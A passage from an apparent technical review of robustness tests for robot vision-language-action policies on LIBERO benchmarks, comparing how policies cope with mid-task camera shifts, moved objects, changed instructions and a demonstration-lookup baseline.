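| GR00T N1.7 | VLA | 69.3 | 50.0 | −19.3 | 33.7% | −31.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 64.3 | 43.2 | −21.1 | 37.1% | −35.6 |
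| DiT4DiT | WAM | 65.1 | 39.4 | −25.7 | 42.3% | −31.5 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 62.6 | 37.7 | −24.9 | 43.3% | −55.9 |
| Light-WAM | WAM | 54.8 | 37.3 | −17.5 | 37.9% | −3.0 |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | 42.0 | 24.0 | −18.0 | 49.8% | −28.1 |
| SmolVLA | VLA | 26.1 | 15.0 | −11.0 | 56.1% | −14.7 |

Every policy did 11.0 to 25.7 points worse after a change and failed 20.8% to 56.1% of the cases it solved without one. Policies that solved fewer Base cases tended to fail a larger share of them after a change. These figures slightly understate the harm, because in 3% to 12% of pairs the gripper never got close enough to trigger the change.

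Averaged over the 14 policies, moving the target costs 40 points, image corruption 30, moving the destination 28 and moving the camera 26. Extra objects cost 12, and the other three changes cost 5 or less. Camera shifts therefore rank lower here than in LIBERO-Plus, but this ranking, too, depends on the size of each change. Each kind of change comes in two fixed versions, and π0.5's success differed by 35.6 points between the two versions of the camera shift. (The two versions use different source cases, so some of that gap may come from the tasks.)

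Failures are also harder to interpret when the target moves than when the camera does, because a camera shift leaves the physical task unchanged. Automated checks confirmed that each new target position was valid and visible, but Zhang and colleagues had not finished human checks that the tasks were still feasible.

### The same camera shift at two different times

A policy that fails after a mid-task camera shift may be unable to use the new view at all, or it may be unable to cope with the switch. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran three policies on all 1,000 camera cases under three conditions: with the original view throughout, with the changed view from the start, and with the change made mid-task. The success rates in percent were:

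| Policy | Original view | Changed from the start | Changed mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| π0.5 | 79.5 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5 | 68.8 | 72.6 |

For X-VLA and π0.5, most of the drop in performance comes from the new view itself, since they do even worse when they see it from the start. All three policies do better when the camera moves later, by 11.1, 4.0 and 3.8 points. The 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero, even when they account for the cases sharing only 40 tasks.

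The "original view" is the camera view in the source case, which is not always the nominal view. Under the benchmark's quotas, 130 of the 1,000 cases come from categories that had already altered the camera.

X-VLA's 1.3% could just be due to an extreme camera shift, so Zhang and colleagues repeated its runs with every camera change scaled down. The last column gives the number of rollouts, out of 1,000 with the view changed from the start, that failed without the gripper coming within 18 cm of the designated object.

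| Size of shift | Changed from the start | Changed mid-task | Never within 18 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.0 | 51.7 | 119 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 29.1 | 305 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 12.4 | 516 |

At a quarter of the full camera shift, X-VLA loses almost half of its 68.2% success rate if it starts in the changed view. Most of those failures happen close to the object: in 521 rollouts, the arm came within 18 cm of it and then failed. The full shift more often keeps the arm from getting near the object. The advantage of a later camera change is largest at half the shift, at 22.1 points, probably because at the full shift X-VLA fails almost regardless of when the camera moves.

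### Why a later change can be easier

By the time the camera moves, the policy has completed most of the reach in a familiar view. This matters most for X-VLA. In 106 cases, it succeeded with the original view and with the mid-task change but failed when it started in the new view. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object. HiMem-WAM had 59 such cases, and its gripper stayed that far away in only 2 of them. It usually got near the object and failed afterwards.

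An error that grows with distance also does less harm when the robot has less distance left to travel. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how a moved camera affects the first motion that a policy plans. The direction was 1 to 4 degrees off, but the length was wrong by 17% to 28%. A policy that misjudged the length of a reach by 25% and never corrected the error would miss by 10 cm over 40 cm, but by only 4.5 cm over the last 18 cm. The wrist camera is also more likely to show the object at close range.

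The error in direction is small, unlike in the simple reach example given earlier, where the gripper's heading is off by as much as the camera has rotated. Perhaps these policies take their initial direction partly from memorised trajectories, since LIBERO's objects start in nearly the same places each time.

Actions planned before the camera moves may also help. X-VLA executes 30 actions between camera images, so it may have up to 29 left to execute when the camera moves. Those actions are still as good as they were, because nothing on the table has moved. If the target had moved, they would take the gripper to the wrong place.

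The experiment can't separate these explanations because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the two conditions differ in the states the arm passes through, how long the policy receives the new view and how many steps remain.

### A policy that barely noticed the camera

HiMem-WAM lost only 3.7 points when it started in the changed view and nothing on average when the view changed mid-task. *HiMem-WAM* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar result, with the policy solving 78.2% of the LIBERO-Plus camera variants after training only on the standard demonstrations, slightly more than any policy in the earlier comparison. Light-WAM lost only 3.0 points in the camera pairs. Severe dependence on the training camera is therefore common among policies trained on LIBERO, but not inevitable.

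The reason for HiMem-WAM's robustness is unclear. Before fine-tuning, it learns to predict compressed descriptions of motion, and Sun and colleagues credit this stage with making it more robust in general. But without this stage, it still solves 77.2% of the camera variants. Predicting the future doesn't explain its robustness either, because three other world-action models lost 24 to 32 points in the camera pairs.

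When the camera moved mid-task, HiMem-WAM lost 66 successes and gained 67 others. It therefore lost about 9% of its successes even though the camera movement did no net harm, which supports the suspicion that luck accounts for part of the losses in the main results.

Camera robustness doesn't show that a policy uses vision to correct its motion. HiMem-WAM lost 43.7 points when the target moved and Light-WAM lost 40.7, about as much as the average policy. HiMem-WAM also solved only 38.1% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with a new starting pose. Scene-triggered replay could explain this pattern if the policy recognises the scene from many angles. But a policy that relied mainly on its wrist camera might also be unaffected by the camera shift and then lose sight of a target that moved away. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations because they don't record where the gripper went.

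### Looking more often

If policies fail because they act on old images, they should do better when they get new images more often. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the query interval from 2 to 16 actions for four policies, using a fixed subset of 800 pairs that covers all eight kinds of change. Each cell gives Base success followed by Dynamic success, in percent.

| Actions between looks | X-VLA | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Fast-WAM |
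|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9 / 10.8 | 74.1 / 61.1 | 61.2 / 41.9 | 38.2 / 18.2 |
| 4 | 40.0 / 19.0 | 77.2 / 64.1 | 66.2 / 48.2 | 47.4 / 25.0 |
| 8 | 52.4 / 29.5 | 80.0 / 67.2 | 69.2 / 51.4 | 47.6 / 28.0 |
| 12 | 57.6 / 34.6 | – | 65.5 / 53.2 | 46.8 / 26.4 |
| 16 | 60.4 / 39.2 | – | 66.1 / 50.8 | 43.9 / 25.9 |

Taking a new camera image more often did not close the gap at any setting, and doing so after every second action gave the worst results for all four policies, with or without a camera change. The gap alone can mislead. X-VLA's gap is smallest, at 11.1 points, at an interval of two actions, but only because it then fails most tasks even without the change. It keeps 49% of its Base success at that interval, compared with 65% at an interval of 16. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.7, the number of actions planned at once changed along with the interval, so their results don't isolate the effect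 of more frequent images.

The models usually used a new image soon after the camera moved. In the main runs, the median number of previously planned actions executed after the move was two for π0.5, three or four for OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, and seven for Cosmos Policy and Fast-WAM. Seven actions take about a third of a second at 20 actions a second, the rate implied by Lyu and colleagues' timings in the same simulator.

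Individual cases give more direct evidence that stale actions can't explain all the failures. In the camera experiment, there were 84 cases across the three policies in which a policy succeeded with the original view and with the changed view from the start, but failed when the view changed mid-task. In all 84, the policy received new images after the change, and in 13 it executed no stale actions. Some of the 84 failures may again be due to chance, since π0.5 accounts for 48 of them and failed only one in ten of the cases it had solved under both other conditions.

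### Cameras that keep moving

LIBERO-MAX moves the camera once, abruptly, before the grasp and then keeps it still. A camera on a loose mount may instead drift, so each image comes from a slightly different place. In one test, Lyu and colleagues move and turn the camera continuously over the first 120 control steps, about six seconds. This is harder to correct for than a single shift because an estimate of the camera's position made at the start soon goes out of date.

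*Bridge-WA* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests models under a viewpoint that changes over time in the LIBERO-Dynamic benchmark. Its method raised success there by up to 42 percentage points over its base model, so at least one base model must have failed on 42% or more of the rollouts.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has separate mid-task disturbances for faults that can occur together when a real camera is knocked. One covers camera motion, including shake, drift and a lasting offset, and another covers the loss of a camera's images. A third makes the robot execute an old action chunk for a while before the policy regains control. Researchers could use this third disturbance alone to measure the harm from stale actions while the view stays the same.

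## Tests that change the object or the instruction and watch the motion

A policy that replays a stored motion and a policy that uses its camera images poorly can both fail a task, so a low success rate doesn't show which happened. Researchers can learn more by changing the task so that the trained motion is wrong, for example by moving a bowl or asking for a different object, and then checking where the arm goes.

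### Films and success rates in LIBERO-PRO

In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that policies memorise: videos of single rollouts and success rates over many. In the videos, which use a LIBERO-Object task, the arm must put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When alphabet soup replaced the dressing, the arm picked up the soup. With the bottle removed, the gripper closed on air. When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm picked up the dressing with nearly the same motion as before.

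Only the grasp on air shows the arm continuing a motion when the object is missing. Picking up the soup doesn't show this, because a policy that used its images to reach for whatever stood in the usual place would have done the same. The gibberish test concerns language rather than vision, since a policy could ignore the words and still track the bottle closely. It's also unclear what the arm should have done in that test, because no demonstration shows an arm staying still. The videos come without counts, so they don't show how often any of these behaviours occur.

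The success rates are for OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 rollouts per task. Changing the objects' colours, textures and sizes made little difference. Rewording the instruction also made little difference, although Zhou and colleagues describe the policies in their introduction as severely sensitive to paraphrase. Moving the objects or changing the task reduced success to nearly zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of rollouts on LIBERO-Goal after the objects were moved, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

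π0.5's 38% average comes from solving four of the ten tasks in 88% to 98% of rollouts and never solving the other six. For example, it usually put the wine bottle on the rack but never put the bowl on the plate. The average therefore depends heavily on which new arrangement each task happened to get, and the 500 rollouts are much weaker evidence than 500 independent layouts would be.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the target by increasing distances. Success rates fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the displacement passed about 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at about 0.4 (20 and 40 cm, if the unit is the metre). The researchers' success curve fits poorly with their claim that even small offsets send the arm to the old location. A gripper that always returned there would miss a bottle 10 cm away, so any success at such distances means that the model used the images to adjust its motion.

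### Where the gripper first closes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify what the films suggest in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. (They are not the group behind LIBERO-MAX.) They ran six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. One test, taken from LIBERO-PRO, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. The other kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it.

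The second test separates two behaviours that look identical in the first. An arm that follows the scene goes to where that scene's usual target stands, while one that follows the instruction goes to where the newly requested object stood in the demonstrations for that object, even though something else is there now. The table counts where the gripper first closed, and some rows don't add up to the total because it sometimes closed elsewhere.

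| Policy | Rollouts per test | Swap: old place | Swap: requested object | New request: scene's usual target | New request: requested object's training place | New request: requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
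| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

After the swap, five of the six policies went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 rollouts and never closed the gripper on that object first. π0.5 closed on the requested object first in 42 of 200 rollouts, but in 14 of those the object was now where the target sits in other tasks, so memorisation could also explain those 14.

The policies split into two groups when the instruction changed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly moved to where the scene's usual target stood, which Zhang, Li and colleagues call a scene shortcut. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly followed an instruction shortcut, in which the wording determines which familiar place the robot moves to. The first section described replay triggered by the scene, but the instruction can trigger it instead.

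*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) also found that the models relied more on an object's position than on its appearance. An extra object that shared the target's colour or shape lowered π0.5's success rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points. But when a competing object stood in the target's original position, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2% to 22.3%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.0% to 4.3%. Contact records show that the gripper more often touched only the wrong object.

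A competing object at the old place makes the test harder because the gripper can grasp that object instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues also ran a version without one, in which they moved the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle of LIBERO-Goal to six new positions each and left the old places empty. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which the gripper first closed on the target, followed by the percentage that completed the task.

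| Policy | Moved less than 20 cm | Moved 20 to 30 cm | Moved more than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0 / 0.0 | 2.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| π0 | 42.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| π0-FAST | 80.0 / 17.5 | 50.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 100.0 / 47.5 | 55.0 / 57.5 | 24.0 / 6.0 |

This broadly agrees with Zhou and colleagues' curve, with π0 failing beyond 20 cm and π0.5 lasting longer. The first two columns rest on only 40 rollouts per policy and the last on 100, so the exact percentages are rough. (Success can exceed first closes, as in π0.5's middle column, because an arm can recover from a bad first grasp.)

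The gap between the two numbers in each cell matters more. π0.5 went to every object that had moved less than 20 cm but still failed more than half of those tasks. These failures came after a correct reach, perhaps in the grasp or on the way to the destination. A study that reported only success would have counted all of them as possible memorisation. The same gap appears on LIBERO-PRO's own goal suite, where Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, after a position change, π0.5 closed on the right target in 75.8% of rollouts but completed the task in only 33.2%.

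Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a policy heads for a familiar place and uses its images to adjust the path if the object is close enough to that place. This would explain why π0 and π0-FAST reach some objects nearby but almost none beyond 30 cm. Whether a policy replays a movement or corrects it visually would also depend on how far the object is from the familiar place, with a different limit for each policy.

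### Blank instructions and substituted goals

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction to test how much it relies on language. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO-Object, and they report a significant drop only on LIBERO-Long. They conclude that the network had in practice become a vision-action model that does not use language.

They then changed both the instruction and the success condition to another object in the same scene, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success fell nearly to zero, most severely for OpenVLA-OFT, and in the rollouts they examined, the arm still tended to move toward the original object. The counts above support this for OpenVLA-OFT, whose gripper went to the scene's usual target in all 100 rollouts with a new request.

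The π models respond to instructions, so Fei and colleagues' stronger conclusion that almost all models ignore them doesn't hold here. A new request changed π0's destination in at least 197 of 200 rollouts, although the gripper never closed on the requested object first. π0 and OpenVLA-OFT would both score near zero with a substituted goal, even though the words strongly affected π0 and had no visible effect on OpenVLA-OFT. Trying to fix π0 by making it more responsive to instructions might therefore strengthen the shortcut.

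Results with a blank instruction also mean different things in different suites. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO-Object as varying the objects within a fixed layout, so a policy can identify each task from its scene. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy that received no instructions and always completed the same goal would succeed in about 10% of rollouts.

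It's therefore odd that OpenVLA-OFT lost much of its success only on LIBERO-Long. If it really kept its score on LIBERO-Goal, it must have inferred the task from the images in some other way, such as from small differences between the starting states recorded for each task. *LangForce* (2026) gives a partial hint, reporting that a conventionally trained baseline predicted the key nouns of LIBERO-Goal instructions from images alone with less uncertainty than the paper's own model. *LangForce* attributes this to overconfidence learned from spurious correlations, since the scenes are ambiguous. But an image taken during the motion would also show where the arm is heading, which would be a real clue to the task.

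### Do the policies ignore visual feedback?

Fei and colleagues conclude that some models execute a "bare memorization of the trajectory instead of relying on visual feedback". This seems to contradict their own blackout test, in which success collapsed when the models received no images.

Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts when only the third-person camera was blacked out. Fei and colleagues ran this test to explain why some policies lose only about 10 points when the lighting changes, so the three come from a favourable group. In the main results, the policies that best fit this description are OpenVLA-OFT, its version trained on all suites, RIPT-VLA, π0 and π0-FAST, all of which have a wrist camera. The test therefore shows only how well such a policy can perform when it still has a wrist image.

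A network can also fail on a black frame because its training data contained none. *LIBERO-VPro* makes it possible to estimate this effect. It removed OpenVLA-OFT's wrist image at test time, in some cases by substituting a constant image or a copy of the other camera's view, and success fell from 97.0% to 15.3%. But a version that Kim and colleagues trained without a wrist camera reached 95.3%. The third-person image evidently holds enough information for the tasks, so most of the 82-point loss must come from the broken input format. Unfamiliar input could also explain part of the collapse under all-black images.

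A better test uses images that look normal but are out of date. *LIBERO-VPro* delays one camera's images, freezes them or replays older ones, while the other camera stays current. Average success across its six policies fell to between 17% and 35%. For five of the six, outdated images from the wrist camera reduced success more than outdated images from the other camera. These drops are hard to reconcile with blind replay, since outdated but normal-looking images shouldn't disturb a motion that doesn't depend on them.

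*LIBERO-Pro2.0* freezes the images partway through a rollout and compares success with live and frozen images, both with and without a disturbance. It combines the four success rates into one number,

G = (L₁ − F₁) − (L₀ − F₀),

where L stands for live images, F for frozen ones, 1 for rollouts with a disturbance and 0 for rollouts without. A negative G means that live images help less after a disturbance than they normally do. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of rollouts with live images and 0.0% with frozen ones, and G was −46.1 points. It follows that

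L₀ − F₀ = 5.4 + 46.1 = 51.5 points.

Freezing the images made OpenVLA-OFT fail about half its rollouts even when nothing in the scene had changed, so the model depends heavily on its cameras in the normal task. Its G is negative not because it ignores them, but because it fails so often after the target moves, even with live images, that freezing them can lower its success rate only slightly.

Blind replay is therefore an unlikely explanation for these policies, but scene-triggered replay remains possible. A policy that receives only the current observation needs live images to track how far through a stored motion it is. If the image freezes with the gripper halfway to the bowl, the policy may keep producing the halfway action. Proprioception could supply some information about progress, but the policy learned to use it alongside live images. Failure with frozen images shows that the policy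 needs feedback about its progress, but not that it follows the object.

The masking tests in *LIBERO-VPro* provide similar evidence. Hiding the target object in the images left average success between 81% and 93%, while hiding the gripper or the points of contact left it between 16% and 72%. Hiding the gripper lowered success the most. A policy that depends more on seeing the gripper than the object could be using the images to monitor a memorised motion. But some of the masks cover only part of the object, and a mask that covers an object exactly still shows where it is, so a policy could use the mask to find the object.

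No form of pure replay fully explains the policies' behaviour. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* replaced the policy after a disturbance with recorded actions from an undisturbed rollout. For five policies, average success was 17 to 41 points lower than when the policy continued by itself. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the policies most prone to returning to old locations, had the largest drop. The comparison is somewhat biased against replay, because the recorded actions may not suit the arm's position when the replay began. The result still suggests that even OpenVLA-OFT benefits from its images in a way that a recording can't reproduce.

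The evidence therefore supports only part of Fei and colleagues' conclusion. The policies often do reach for a memorised destination, which the scene or the instruction selects. But they also use their images throughout the motion, at least to track its progress and, in some policies, to correct it over short distances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from the same group as LIBERO-PRO, describes much the same failures as the earlier paper but adds that they "do not by themselves establish memorization as the underlying failure mechanism".

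### Heavier objects

Moving an object makes the trained destination wrong. In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) kept the destination the same but increased the object's mass, so the trained lift might no longer suit it. LIBERO gives every object the same low density, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 g in the demonstrations. In the heavy condition, it weighed 308.9 g.

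For 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction indicated the change in mass ("full carton of milk"). For 10 tasks with mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same and the images showed coffee or soup inside. Six VLAs attempted every task 20 times per condition. Two further conditions kept the original mass and changed only the instruction, to "carton of milk" and "empty carton of milk".

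The heavier objects lowered every policy's success, but in the language tasks most of the drop came from the wording. SmolVLA fell from 71% to 12% when the container was described as "full" and made heavier. Most of that drop had already appeared when the container was called "empty" and kept its original mass, and no policy lost more than 8 further points when it became "full" at the new mass. π0.5 and VLA-JEPA stayed within 5 points of their original success under every wording. In the tasks with visible contents, which don't depend on wording, π0-FAST fell from 93% to 74% and π0.5 from 90% to 77%.

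To see whether the policies lifted differently, Xu compared the first ten actions after the grasp. Let d(O, X) be the average distance between actions in the original condition O and a changed condition X, and let d(O, O) and d(X, X) be the average distances between repeated rollouts within each condition. The measure is

R = d(O, X) / ½[d(O, O) + d(X, X)].

If R is about 1, the change altered the motion no more than repeating the task did. Most values of R for the vertical motion lay between 0.97 and 1.07.

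SmolVLA was an exception, at 1.35 to 1.40 in the language tasks. It lifted more slowly when the instruction described the container as full, but almost as slowly when the instruction said "empty", so it was reacting to unfamiliar wording. When the images showed contents, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster, whereas people lift heavier objects more slowly. Xu concludes that the policies don't adapt their motion to mass.

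The study tests whether a policy predicts an object's weight before lifting it, so a policy could fail the test and still respond well to new images. No LIBERO demonstration links a full mug with a heavy one, so a policy could only have learned that link from earlier training. For π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which plan 50 actions at a time, Xu also kept only lifts in which all ten actions came from the same plan as the grasp. This isolates the policy's prediction of the weight but excludes any correction it made after new images showed the object slipping.

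### Failures with several explanations

Some tests require behaviour that no demonstration contains, which makes failure hard to attribute to memory. Zhou and colleagues found a policy that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. They describe the arm as replaying fragments of trained motions. It's also possible that the policy had never learned to continue after finishing a task.

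*LIBERO-VPro* controls better for this problem. It changed the physical state of an object or container, for example by closing a drawer so that the arm must open it first, and separately made the state look ambiguous without changing it. The six policies succeeded in 25% to 30% of rollouts when an object's pose really changed and in 69% to 94% when it only looked ambiguous, so visual ambiguity isn't the main difficulty. But the control doesn't distinguish a policy that repeats its usual routine despite having other skills from one that lacks the skill to do anything else.

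LIBERO-Gen is designed to separate such cases by specifying in advance how each test differs from the training data. It was introduced in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, and has three levels: conditions like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. The best policy tested, π0.5, reached 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations, so it seems to handle a new layout of familiar things much more easily than a new task. According to the paper, the main failure modes are unstable perception and a collapse in action binding, which suggests that memorisation involves more than one fault and needs more than one fix.

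A gripper may close exactly where the object used to be for more than one reason. The policy may have failed to locate the object in its new position, or it may have located the object correctly while some other influence on its actions pulled the arm back. Video and contact records can't distinguish these cases, because the motion looks the same and the difference lies inside the network. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that both occur, with π0 closer to the first and π0.5 to the second.

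These tests also don't show that memorised destinations cause the failures with moved cameras. OpenVLA-OFT moved to the old location in every rollout after the swap, yet it solved more than half of the camera variants in LIBERO-Plus. These results are compatible because a remembered destination is still correct when only the camera moves.

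## Benchmark audits and policies that only look up demonstrations

When only the camera moves, the demonstrated motions remain correct, so a policy that only copies demonstrations could pass a camera test if it still finds the right ones. Grachev and colleagues built the lookup (or retrieval) policy described in the first section to see how much of a LIBERO score requires more than copying the training data.

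### How the retrieval policy chooses an action

The policy has a memory where a VLA has a trained action network. Grachev and colleagues stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 frames in all, each with the action chunk that came after it. Their main version, which they call multimodal, then works as follows:

1. ResNet-18, a small network already trained to classify photographs, turns each camera image into a 4 × 4 grid of features. The policy adds proprioception, the instruction, the time since the start and some recent observations.
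2. It computes a distance from the current observation q to every stored frame i, d(q, i) = Σᵣ (wᵣ / sᵣ) · dᵣ(q, i). Here dᵣ is the distance in one kind of input r, sᵣ brings the different inputs to a common scale, and wᵣ sets how much each one counts.
3. It takes the 13 nearest frames, with at most one from any demonstration.
4. It averages their action chunks, giving frame i the softmax weight αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ / τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly the average favours the closest frames.

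Suppose there are only three neighbours, at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the temperature is 0.1. The exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368, e⁻² = 0.135 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018, which gives weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If the three demonstrators moved the gripper forward by 10, 12 and 20 mm, the policy moves it by 10.9 mm. The demonstrations don't have to contain that exact motion, so the policy can interpolate between two bowl positions. But it can't move further than the largest motion it averages.

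The implementation also divides each distance by the neighbours' average distance, so doubling all three distances leaves the weights unchanged. Under the simpler formula, doubling them would raise the nearest frame's weight to 0.88. With this scaling, the policy acts the same way whether its neighbours are close or far, and it has no way to stop when nothing in memory resembles the scene.

Grachev and colleagues tested two other versions. The ResNet version compares only images, searches only the demonstrations of the instructed task and executes a whole chunk of actions before it searches again. The "LAC key" version adds one trained layer that adjusts the image features so that frames with similar features tend to precede similar actions. In the standard 2,000 LIBERO rollouts, the ResNet version succeeded 88.7% of the time, the multimodal version 91.7% and the LAC key version 93.0%.

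The first two involve no policy training, but Grachev and colleagues tuned the settings by success rate on 10 of the 50 official starting states for each task. The multimodal version scored 91.6% on the other 40 states, so the tuning hardly inflated its result.

### What the lookup depends on

Each row of the table changes one part of the multimodal version, and π0.5 is included for comparison. All figures are success rates in percent.

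| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 88.0 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Nearest neighbour only | 77.2 | 90.6 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 78.6 |
| Raw images of 16 × 16 pixels | 79.0 | 0.0 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| Instruction ignored | 77.6 | 99.6 | 8.8 | 72.4 | 64.6 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations | 83.8 | 87.0 | 90.2 | 48.6 | 77.4 |
| Third-person camera only | 78.0 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 63.8 | 82.1 |
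| Wrist camera only | 87.0 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 71.2 | 87.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |

π0.5 is six points better on average, and practically all of that comes from LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Long. On the other two suites, looking up demonstrations does as well as one of the best VLAs available.

Averaging over neighbours raises success by 13 points, but the exact number of neighbours matters little, with success staying between 89.4% and 92.7% for 4 to 32 neighbours. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026), which also uses lookup policies as baselines on LIBERO, chose a similar number, ten, because it gave a smaller error in predicting held-out actions than 1, 5 or 20. That baseline also replaces the averaged gripper command with the nearest demonstrated one, presumably because an average of "open" and "closed" could leave the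 gripper half shut.

Averaging can also fail when demonstrators take different routes. If half passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path would run straight into it. The multimodal version guards against this by giving less weight to neighbours that differ from the majority. A plain weighted mean scores only one point less, which is within the margin of error, apparently because people who recorded the same LIBERO task moved similarly.

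Raw pixels score low on average, but their results differ sharply between task suites. Thumbnails of 16 × 16 pixels reach 91.0% on LIBERO-Goal but 0% on LIBERO-Object. Grachev and colleagues attribute the failure on LIBERO-Object to several small objects sharing a scene.

Ignoring the instruction lowers the lookup policy's average score by 27.1 points. Most of the drop comes from LIBERO-Goal, where the score falls to 8.8%, close to the 10% expected of a policy that always pursues the same goal. On LIBERO-Object the score drops by only 0.2 points. OpenVLA-OFT apparently kept its LIBERO-Goal score with a blank instruction, which is more puzzling given that the lookup policy could not identify the task from the images alone.

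With a tenth of the demonstrations, or about four per task, the lookup policy still scores 77.4%, slightly more than the original OpenVLA's 76.5%. Even that may be an underestimate, because the policy takes 13 neighbours, each from a different demonstration, so most must come from other tasks. The softmax may give those neighbours little weight, though. A few demonstrations can be enough because the objects barely move between rollouts, and *PointACT* (2026) calls the LIBERO set-up relatively easy for that reason.

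### Lookup compared with open-loop replay

Even the version with a single neighbour, which Grachev and colleagues describe as replaying the nearest demonstration, is closed-loop. The multimodal version searches again at every control step, so a new image can lead it to another moment of the recording or to a different recording. If the gripper drifts left, the nearest frames will tend to show a demonstrator's gripper also on the left, and the actions that followed will tend to bring it back. The policy also doesn't depend on elapsed time, since removing it from the distance lowers performance by only 0.4 points.

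No published result for true open-loop replay on LIBERO's test states appears to exist, although it would be simple to run.

The closest evidence comes from groups that replay demonstrations to find and remove faulty ones. *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), for example, replays each recording from its own starting state. Grachev and colleagues have 1,693 of the original 2,000 demonstrations. If all the missing ones were removed because playback failed, about 85% of the originals replayed successfully.

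Test rollouts would be harder because the objects start in different positions from those in the demonstrations. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) reports that on three LIBERO suites, no demonstration begins in an official test state, although the starting states of the demonstrations and the tests come from the same distribution. How much this matters depends on how the demonstration is chosen. In the 5 cm square of the earlier example, the bowl in a randomly chosen demonstration would be 2.6 cm from the present one on average, compared with less than half a centimetre for the nearest demonstration. Replay might fail often with a random demonstration but seldom with the nearest.

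Replay can fail even when nothing has moved. In *DexArena*, Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026) replayed 4,112 recordings of simulated robot hands from their exact starting states, and 3,222 (78%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 98% for opening and closing things to 65% for insertion and assembly. Tiny differences in how the simulator computes contact build up over time, and a replay cannot correct them. LIBERO's two-fingered gripper makes simpler contacts, so these rates don't apply to it directly.

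### The lookup policy on LIBERO-Plus

Grachev and colleagues also ran their three lookup policies and nine public VLAs on the same 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, 60 from each category. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 68 | 78 | 92 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 83 | 85.5 |
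| MolmoAct2 | 73 | 67 | 87 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 82 | 82.6 |
| Lookup, multimodal | 73 | 58 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 92 | 67 | 82.4 |
| Lookup, LAC key | 88 | 58 | 90 | 90 | 82 | 88 | 75 | 81.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 63 | 63 | 87 | 95 | 97 | 85 | 72 | 80.2 |
| Lookup, ResNet | 68 | 48 | 77 | 92 | 85 | 88 | 70 | 75.5 |
| VLA-JEPA | 55 | 58 | 88 | 92 | 93 | 55 | 77 | 74.0 |
| Evo-1 | 53 | 48 | 82 | 88 | 92 | 73 | 63 | 71.4 |
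| X-VLA | 7 | 83 | 77 | 93 | 93 | 42 | 57 | 64.5 |
| π0 | 67 | 27 | 12 | 43 | 58 | 52 | 42 | 42.9 |
| SmolVLA | 25 | 13 | 22 | 43 | 45 | 10 | 37 | 27.9 |
| π0-FAST | 10 | 15 | 33 | 43 | 37 | 0 | 42 | 25.7 |

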